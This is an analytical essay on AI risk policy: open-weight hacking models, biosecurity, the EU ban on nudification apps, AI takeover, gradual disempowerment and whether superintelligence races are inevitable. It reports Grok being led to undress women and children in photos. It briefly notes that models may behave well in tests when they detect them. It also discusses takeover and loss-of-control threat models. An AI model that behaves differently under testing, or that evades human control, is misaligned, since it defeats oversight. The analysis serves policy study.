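In October 2026 so many critical software flaws came to light that people began calling the month "Black October". They included PHP2Shell and several flaws in GitLab, a service for storing and managing code. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) returns to a claim Lambert had made a few weeks earlier, that the world would have been "more or less fine" if the weights of Mythos Preview had leaked in April. When Lambert made that claim, GLM-5.3 had been public for over a month, and little had visibly changed.

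That view contradicted some prominent warnings. The podcast host Rob Wiblin, for example, said in April that it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals or hostile states got hold of Mythos.

By 30 October, Lambert was nervous about the earlier view but still largely held it. Lambert still expected people to muddle through, but "fine" now seemed the wrong word for a period in which the software industry would have to change how it works, at considerable expense.

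The harm that Lambert describes was serious but limited. Specialists who respond to cyberattacks and companies that run large digital services were under strain, but Lambert had not seen public infrastructure go down. Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange, paused withdrawals at the end of the month because it suspected that hackers had stolen billions of dollars. Lambert doesn't link the suspected theft to any AI model, and thieves were robbing cryptocurrency companies long before Mythos.

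The disclosures are ambiguous evidence. People usually disclose flaws so that others can fix them, so a wave of disclosures may show defenders doing their job. The wave also started before GLM-5.3 was available. In early July, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) was already reporting a spike after Mythos. But published flaws can also help attackers, as the Firefox experiment found, so the wave may lead to more break-ins later.

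A quiet September also doesn't show that a leak of Mythos in April would have been harmless, because defenders had been using Mythos for almost five months by the time GLM-5.3 came out. If their work prevented attacks, September was quiet partly because of the restriction that Lambert thought unnecessary. Two months is also a short time to judge a model that people can keep forever. The episode is evidence against the prediction of immediate disaster, but it doesn't show how much the delay helped.

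Even so, Anthropic's restriction and Z.ai's two-week delay had relatively small downsides and gave defenders some time. Keeping the capability scarce for years would have required governments to control Chinese developers as well as American ones. For hacking, it makes more sense to accept that the capability will spread, keep its harmful use illegal, and delay the most powerful open releases whenever defenders can use the extra time.

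### Why biology is different

AI also gives more people access to dangerous biological knowledge. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, models outperform experts with PhDs on some biology and chemistry tasks. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than the American comparison models.

Kapoor and Narayanan recommend resilience for both hacking and biology, but defenders need much longer to prepare for a biological attack. A software company can send a fix to millions of computers within a week. Even the fastest Covid-19 vaccines took almost a year to reach the public, and each person then had to receive a dose. If an open-weight model gave people a serious new ability to make pathogens, a lag of four to seven months would be far too short to develop a vaccine and produce it for everyone.

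The harm would also be harder to reverse than that of most cyberattacks. A pandemic could kill millions, and an outbreak can keep growing after the attacker has stopped. Under the cost model, a loss that large justifies trying to prevent it even when the chance of success is much lower.

Restricting biological help may also hurt honest users less. Every software maker benefits from a tool that finds flaws in its code, but very few people have a legitimate need for detailed help with dangerous pathogens. Developers can therefore hold back this narrow ability while offering the rest of the model. Doing so would still hinder some legitimate work, including work on vaccines and treatments.

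Another advantage for defenders in biology is that an attacker needs more than information. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that the attacker still has to get materials, use specialised equipment and master practical skills that written instructions don't convey. Success on an AI company's written test therefore overstates what a novice could do in a laboratory.

These physical steps offer chokepoints that hacking lacks. Companies that make DNA to order can screen requests for parts of dangerous organisms and refuse to fill them, which is a form of avoidance in the sense used for phishing. Screening works the same way whether the customer got the idea from a closed model, an open one or a textbook.

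Screening has the same threshold problem as the fraud prosecutions that needed all ten countries. A government that wants this chokepoint to last has to cover every supplier and work with other countries. Kapoor and Narayanan also suggest tracking dangerous materials and asking trusted experts to test the system for gaps. These measures involve inspection and some loss of privacy, but for far fewer people than trying to control every capable AI model would.

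If screening fails, a country still needs ways to limit an outbreak. Toner, who claims no expertise in biosecurity, suggests stockpiling protective equipment, monitoring for new diseases, and developing vaccines and drugs that work against many pathogens. These would also help in a natural pandemic, so the money would not be wasted if no one ever used AI to make a weapon.

OpenAI wrote in the safety document for its research tool, Deep Research, that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. Toner concluded that the adaptation buffer for this capability, the time available to prepare, had already begun.

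## AI harms whose acceptance is refused or disputed

The argument for accepting that hacking ability will spread depends on defenders having time to prepare and on people being able to repair most of the damage. Many people reject this reasoning for sexual deepfakes because each victim is a particular person who never agreed to bear the risk. The worry about losing control of AI is that people could no longer repair the damage. Some people make a different, disputed argument for accepting superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost everything. They say society has to accept it because someone will build it whatever anyone else does.

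### Sexual deepfakes and the European ban

A sexual deepfake is a realistic fake image or video of a real person naked or in a sexual act. "Nudification" apps and websites make one from an ordinary photo within minutes and require no technical skill. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) cites a count of nearly 90 schools and 600 students affected worldwide. It also describes how, in late December 2025, users of the social network X got the chatbot Grok to undress women and children in photos. Grok was producing more than 6,700 images an hour.

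Nobody can take back the capability to create nudified images with AI. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026), a study of nudification on the forum 4chan, found that people there mainly used two families of open models, Stable Diffusion and Wan, and that neither had effective protections.

Since 2 December 2026, the EU has nonetheless banned offering or using AI systems that make realistic sexual images of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. The European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply* gives the maximum fine as €35 million or 7 percent of a company's worldwide turnover. The deal negotiators reached in May also covered systems sold without reasonable safety measures, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026). A company therefore can't escape the ban by calling its product a general image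 editor.

The EU's ban on AI nudifiers had changed little by the end of its first day. Mantzarlis (2026), in *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today*, reported that nine of the ten most visited nudification sites were still accessible in Germany and Italy. Most sites only asked users to confirm that the person in the photo had consented. In a test of ten sites with a realistic picture of a nonexistent person, none rejected the picture, eight began undressing the figure without payment, and six showed a nude result for free. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) quotes Lena Schilling, an Austrian member of the European Parliament who has herself been a target of deepfakes: "A ban that nobody enforces is like a speed limit without speed cameras." One day is too short to judge the law, but Schilling is right that it won't close these sites without enforcement.

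### Pressure on the companies around the tools

An anonymous site operator abroad can ignore a European fine. But the operator needs other companies to host the site, bring in visitors and collect money, and many of those companies have offices and large revenues in Europe. Ding and colleagues mapped 11 kinds of technology that support sexual deepfakes. Several of them are possible chokepoints:

| Who could act | Evidence that it matters | How people get round it |
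|---|---|---|
| App stores | A 2026 investigation found 55 apps on Google Play and 47 in Apple's store that could undress women in photos; both companies then removed dozens | Use a website |
| Hosting and delivery companies | Amazon and Cloudflare served 62 of 85 nudification sites in one audit | Move to another host |
| Sign-in services | Google's login worked on 53 of the 85 | Create an account by email |
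| Payment companies | 47 American state attorneys general asked them to cut off sellers | Pay in cryptocurrency |
| Sites that host models | Civitai banned models of real people in 2025 | Users copied more than 5,000 of the models to another site |

On the day the ban took effect, the Commission began by asking Google, Apple and Meta what they were doing to stop nudification apps from spreading through their services. It asked under the Digital Services Act, an older law on online platforms.

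Brand owners could close down sellers of pirated software through payment companies, but the same approach will probably work less well against nudification. The software sellers needed card payments, whereas some nudification sites give the first image away, and someone using an open model pays nobody. Earlier research on cutting off payments to harmful sites found that it deterred them only a little, because they switched to cryptocurrency or less scrupulous advertisers.

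The best evidence on the effect of losing a supplier comes from MrDeepfakes, the best-known site for sexual deepfakes. It closed in May 2025 after a service provider cut it off. A week earlier, the US House of Representatives had passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images without consent, including AI-generated ones. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, studied what happened next on three other sites.

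Researchers counted weekly posts in each site's deepfake sections. To estimate what would have happened without the law and the closure, they used a weighted mix of the site's other pornographic sections that had closely tracked the deepfake section beforehand. Over the next 23 weeks, one site's deepfake section had about 737 more posts a week than expected, a section for AI-generated images on another site had about 103 more, and 4chan's request board had almost 3,300 more. In a sample of 1,000 opening posts from that board, 86 percent asked for sexual deepfakes, often of girlfriends, co-workers or classmates.

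The study is good evidence that closing the largest site did not end the activity, and that some of it probably moved elsewhere. It is weaker evidence that the total grew because of the law. Image generators were improving during the same months, which would have increased deepfake posts more than other pornography even without the law, and on one site the rise began weeks before the vote. Most importantly, the study measured the effect of passing a law and losing one site, not of enforcing a ban. Its data end in September 2025, eight months before American platforms had to start removing images, and the researchers found no sign that these three sites were taking anything down.

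Enforcement also requires a way to recognise a nudification tool. *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI* (2026) explains that such tools rely on editing operations that are harmless in themselves and common in ordinary software. The direct way to check is to ask the tool for a nude image, and in one test of 155 face-swapping services, 70 percent complied. But an inspector who does this with photos of real people may create illegal images. Mantzarlis suggests giving regulators full access to how the sites process photos, or letting them test with pictures donated for the purpose.

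### A remedy for victims and a public norm

A ban can help a victim even if it doesn't deter the person who made the image. Under the American law, a platform must remove an intimate image within 48 hours of a valid request. If it doesn't, the victim can report it to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC, *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images*, 2026). In September the Manhattan district attorney used New York law to seize the domain names of 12 deepfake sites with videos of more than 1,200 people. Some victims had not known that anything could be done, according to Greig's *Manhattan DA takes down 12 AI deepfake porn sites* (2026).

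Removal comes late and can be incomplete. In *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They found 50 members, including 46 women, or about one in six of the women in the Parliament. Eight had manipulated images online at the time. Many of the others appeared on pages that placed their portrait beside a link to a nudification app, or in search results for pages that no longer existed. Google still returned results for ten members from a site that authorities had seized almost four months earlier.

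Shultz and colleagues propose that search engines drop a site from their results as soon as the authorities seize it. They also want the law to require hosts, payment companies and app stores to check whom they serve. A victim in the EU now has to find the image and report it, and no EU rule sets a fixed deadline for removal. A legal duty on companies would relieve the victim of much of that work.

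The ban also states a norm. Michael McNamara, who helped steer it through the European Parliament, said the banned apps exist to humiliate and degrade real people, most of them women. A teenager who finds such an app in an official store may reasonably assume that using it is allowed. Nobody has measured how much the law changes that belief, but sport offers some reason to think the norm matters, since a ban can give honest people grounds for complaint even when others often break it.

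A badly drafted law can weaken a norm. Minnesota passed a ban on nudification technology in May 2026, and xAI, the company behind Grok, sued to block it. Masnick (2026), a critic of xAI, thinks people should shun nudification but calls the law far too broad. For example, it covers images of the inner thigh and applies even if the person pictured consented. Masnick reported that a judge ruled against xAI in September, partly because the company had waited almost three months to sue. The European ban avoids one of these objections because it applies only where consent is missing.

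Comparing visits from the EU with visits from elsewhere is now a simple way to test whether the ban works. In October the ten biggest sites had 6.3 million visits from the EU and more than 38 million worldwide. If visits from the EU fall by half within a year while visits from elsewhere hold steady, the ban has probably put off many casual users, though some may have disguised their location. If both figures move together, the EU should put more pressure on the suppliers. Neither result would justify making the tools legal, because the victim's claim to have an image removed doesn't depend on how many other people made one without being punished.

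### Why Toner excludes takeover

Toner recommends adapting to AI misuse, but doesn't expect the same strategy to work against AI systems that take control from people, because nobody has experience of living with machines that are smarter and more capable than humans. By contrast, new technologies have put powerful tools into dangerous hands many times, and societies have usually adapted.

An adaptation buffer also works less well here. If the best available model is the danger, defenders may have no stronger system to help them, and the model may behave well in tests because it can tell it is being tested. A takeover may also be permanent, in which case people could not learn from it and try again.

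Preventing AI takeover looks more feasible than preventing misuse, because the systems most likely to take control are the most capable ones of the day, which only a few companies can afford to build. Export controls on chips can't stop someone from running eight of them in a basement, as Toner says, but they can limit who builds a cluster of hundreds of thousands. Someone can therefore consistently favour adapting to misuse and preventing takeover.

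People could also lose control of AI without a takeover. Bernardi and colleagues consider a gradual loss of control that no person or machine plans. Organisations hand over decisions one by one because AI seems faster or better than a manager, an official or a military commander. The work then becomes too complicated for people to check, so organisations use AI to audit it as well. Eventually AI makes many important decisions alone, and people can no longer oversee them.

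For this danger, Bernardi and colleagues do propose adaptation. As avoidance, governments could forbid automated decisions in high-stakes roles until the systems had proved trustworthy, much as regulators require trials before they approve a drug. As a defence, the law could require a human decision in certain cases. A bill introduced in the US Congress in 2023, for instance, would have kept AI from launching nuclear weapons by itself. Auditors could also examine important AI decisions before anyone acted on them, and the law could protect whistleblowers. As a remedy, an agency could remove a harmful AI system from a powerful role, as competition authorities break up harmful business arrangements.

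Bernardi and colleagues offer these as illustrations and make no claim about how well they would work. The remedy is the least convincing, because an agency can remove an AI system only if it still has staff who understand what the system does and someone who can take over the job. Bernardi and colleagues acknowledge the related problem that some harms may become permanent if left unchecked even for a while, and that institutions may not keep up with the pace of change.

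### When each adaptation adds to the harm

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues give a reason to expect this kind of adaptation to fail. They argue that economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they depend on people. Companies need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and culture needs people to make it and pass it on. Laws and votes also help protect human interests, but much of their strength comes from this dependence. If AI can do the work, institutions depend less on people and face less pressure to treat them well.

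People can lose influence over their government even if no AI system seeks power. Suppose companies in one country replace most of their staff with AI. To prevent hardship, the government taxes the companies and pays everyone an income. This is sensible, but the government now gets its money from a few AI companies instead of millions of workers. The companies then use AI to send the government thousands of detailed proposals, and officials use AI to read them. The country has adapted well to each problem, but citizens now have less to bargain with and officials understand less of what they approve.

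The harm also spreads from one part of society to another. Economic power brings political influence and shapes what people read and watch, so a country can't rely on politics to correct its economy if AI dominates both. A company or country that refuses to hand decisions to AI may fall behind those that hand them over, which makes it hard for anyone to stop alone.

The argument depends on whether formal power can survive without economic power. Pensioners are an encouraging case, since they do little paid work and still have great influence in many democracies. But they are also the parents and future selves of people who work. States that depend on oil revenue offer mixed evidence. Many of them largely ignore their citizens' wishes, but Norway, which was a stable democracy before it found oil, still responds to them. This suggests that a country should strengthen its institutions before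 AI replaces most of its workers.

Sceptics reply that resilience also covers loss of control. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Kapoor and Narayanan argue that people can control AI with many ordinary methods, such as audits, monitoring and limits on what a system can access. They expect organisations to adopt AI slowly where mistakes would have serious consequences, which would leave time to correct errors. They also warn that trying to prevent dangerous AI by restricting it to a few organisations could create single points of failure and make society more fragile.

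This reply works well for partial failures. If one bank's AI makes terrible loans, other banks and the regulator can notice and respond. Limits on access, like those that contain prompt injection, also work whether a system misbehaves because an attacker deceived it or because of its own goals. The reply is weaker where every bank and the regulator rely on similar systems, because they may all miss the same error. It also depends on slow adoption, and competition gives companies a reason to adopt quickly.

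The two sides could agree on a test in which an organisation that relies on AI regularly switches it off for a few days to see whether its staff can still do the essential work. If they can't, the organisation has lost part of its ability to recover, even if everything runs smoothly between tests. Kulveit and colleagues similarly want people to measure how much influence humans are losing, so that they can act while they still have the power to.

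### Will someone build superintelligence whatever anyone does?

People who claim that superintelligence is inevitable usually argue that many actors are able to build it, that these actors have strong incentives to do so, and that nobody could verify an agreement to stop. If all three are true, a company or country that holds back changes only who builds it first.

There are few able actors at present. Nvidia designs most of the advanced chips that AI developers use, TSMC in Taiwan makes nearly all of the most advanced ones, and the Dutch company ASML alone supplies the machines that print them. Restrictions on these chips can slow a capable developer. In November 2026 the United States began requiring licences for some overseas data centres that supply computing power to Chinese companies. Unnamed sources told *The Business Times* that the Chinese developer Moonshot expected the gap between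 its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it lost access to that computing power entirely.

The claim that many actors can build superintelligence is wrong now, but it gets closer to the truth with time and may eventually be right. Toner's point about falling costs applies to superintelligence too, once someone has built it or shown how. Chip controls might therefore support a delay of some years, but they could not keep superintelligence out of reach forever, which is a reason to act early if anyone is going to act.

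The researcher Katja Grace challenged the premise about incentives in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022). She pointed out that people often leave valuable technologies undeveloped, or develop them much more slowly than they could. For example, few scientists have tried to clone people or make heritable changes to their genes, although a country that did so might gain an advantage. Grace also argued that racing makes no sense if the winner is likely to die along with everyone else.

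A simple game with invented numbers shows how much that danger matters. Two countries each decide whether to build superintelligence. A country gains 10 points if it gets superintelligence first and loses 5 if the other country does. If either builds it, there is a 20 percent chance that everyone loses control, in which case both countries lose 100 points. If both build it, each is equally likely to be first. The table shows one country's average result.

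| This country's choice | If the other holds back | If the other builds |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 0 | −24 |
| Build | −12 | −18 |

Each country does best by copying the other. If both hold back they get 0, and if both build they get −18, but in either case neither gains by switching alone. So the two countries may both build simply because each expects the other to, just as companies may all refuse a watermark because each expects the others to refuse.

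If the risk were only 5 percent, building alone would be worth 4.5 and each country would build whatever the other did. That stops being true above about 9 percent. Much of the disagreement about whether a race is inevitable is therefore about how dangerous the technology is. Racing may also make people careless. If it raised the chance of losing control from 20 percent to more than about 26 percent, a country would do better to hold back even when the other was building.

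Grace's examples of restraint have limits. Human cloning offers little profit, whereas AI companies already earn large revenues from systems that are steps towards superintelligence. Each company would also bear only a small part of the damage it might cause. Restraint on biological weapons was partly a deception, because the Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty against them and then secretly ran an enormous programme to make them.

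That history is the best support for the premise about verification. A large AI data centre is easier to find than a biological laboratory, because it needs a huge building and as much electricity as a town. But an inspector outside can't tell whether the chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions. Toner thinks features built into the chips could help verify an agreement between the United States and China, though they need much more technical work. Verification is weak now, but few people have seriously tried to improve it, so its current weakness is poor evidence that it will always be weak.

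Diplomacy in late 2026 gives some support to each side. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) reports that Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" without giving details, and that China's account called for AI to stay "always under human control". *Voice of America* reported that the US Treasury secretary also described an agreement to keep people involved in military decisions, but that no written statement mentioned it. The talks contradict the claim that the two governments will never discuss limits, but they have not produced a public limit on what anyone may build, or a way to check one.

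People can also use the race as an excuse. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) argue that AI developers cite an arms race with China to justify weaker safety standards for military AI. They contrast this with the Cold War, when the engineer Chauncey Starr proposed limiting a person's risk of death from nuclear power to 1 in 10,000 a year. Khlaaf and Myers West consider existential risk from AI speculative, so they are not making Grace's case. But in their example, people still set strict limits during a real arms race. Even the 1 percent risk over ten years in Jones's central case is about 1 in 1,000 a year, ten times Starr's limit.

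### What to do without knowing the answer

Each of the three premises is too uncertain to establish that superintelligence is inevitable, but none is weak enough to make a slowdown likely. Someone who is unsure whether superintelligence is inevitable can still sort the available work by how much it depends on the answer.

| Work | If development can be slowed | If it can't |
|---|---|---|
| Protecting model weights from theft | Stops a thief from undercutting an agreement | Keeps dangerous systems from spreading faster |
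| Research on controlling and monitoring AI | Uses the extra time | Becomes more urgent |
| Keeping people able to work without AI | Preserves the power to change course | Limits the damage from failures |
| Research on verification | Makes an agreement possible | Has little use |
| Campaigning for a treaty | May greatly reduce the risk | Achieves little |
| Helping a careful developer to get there first | May speed up an avoidable race | May reduce the risk |

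The first three are worth funding whatever one believes about the race. Verification research is a gamble, but if it succeeds, better inspection would remove one of the main reasons for thinking that nobody can slow development down.

The value of a treaty campaign or of helping a developer win depends heavily on whether a slowdown is possible. If a treaty campaign would do four times as much good as safety research when a slowdown is possible, and none when it isn't, the campaign is the better use of money for anyone who thinks the chance that a slowdown is possible is above 25 percent. Helping a developer win can do harm if a slowdown is possible, because it makes rivals more likely to race.

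Wrongly refusing to accept a harm is also easier to correct than wrongly accepting it. A government that seeks an agreement and fails can give up next year, but it can't go back and negotiate once it has helped to build an uncontrollable system. Delay still carries a risk, because a careful developer that stops alone may lose its lead to a careless one. The developer can avoid most of that risk by promising to stop only if the others stop and allow inspections, since it loses nothing by offering if they refuse.
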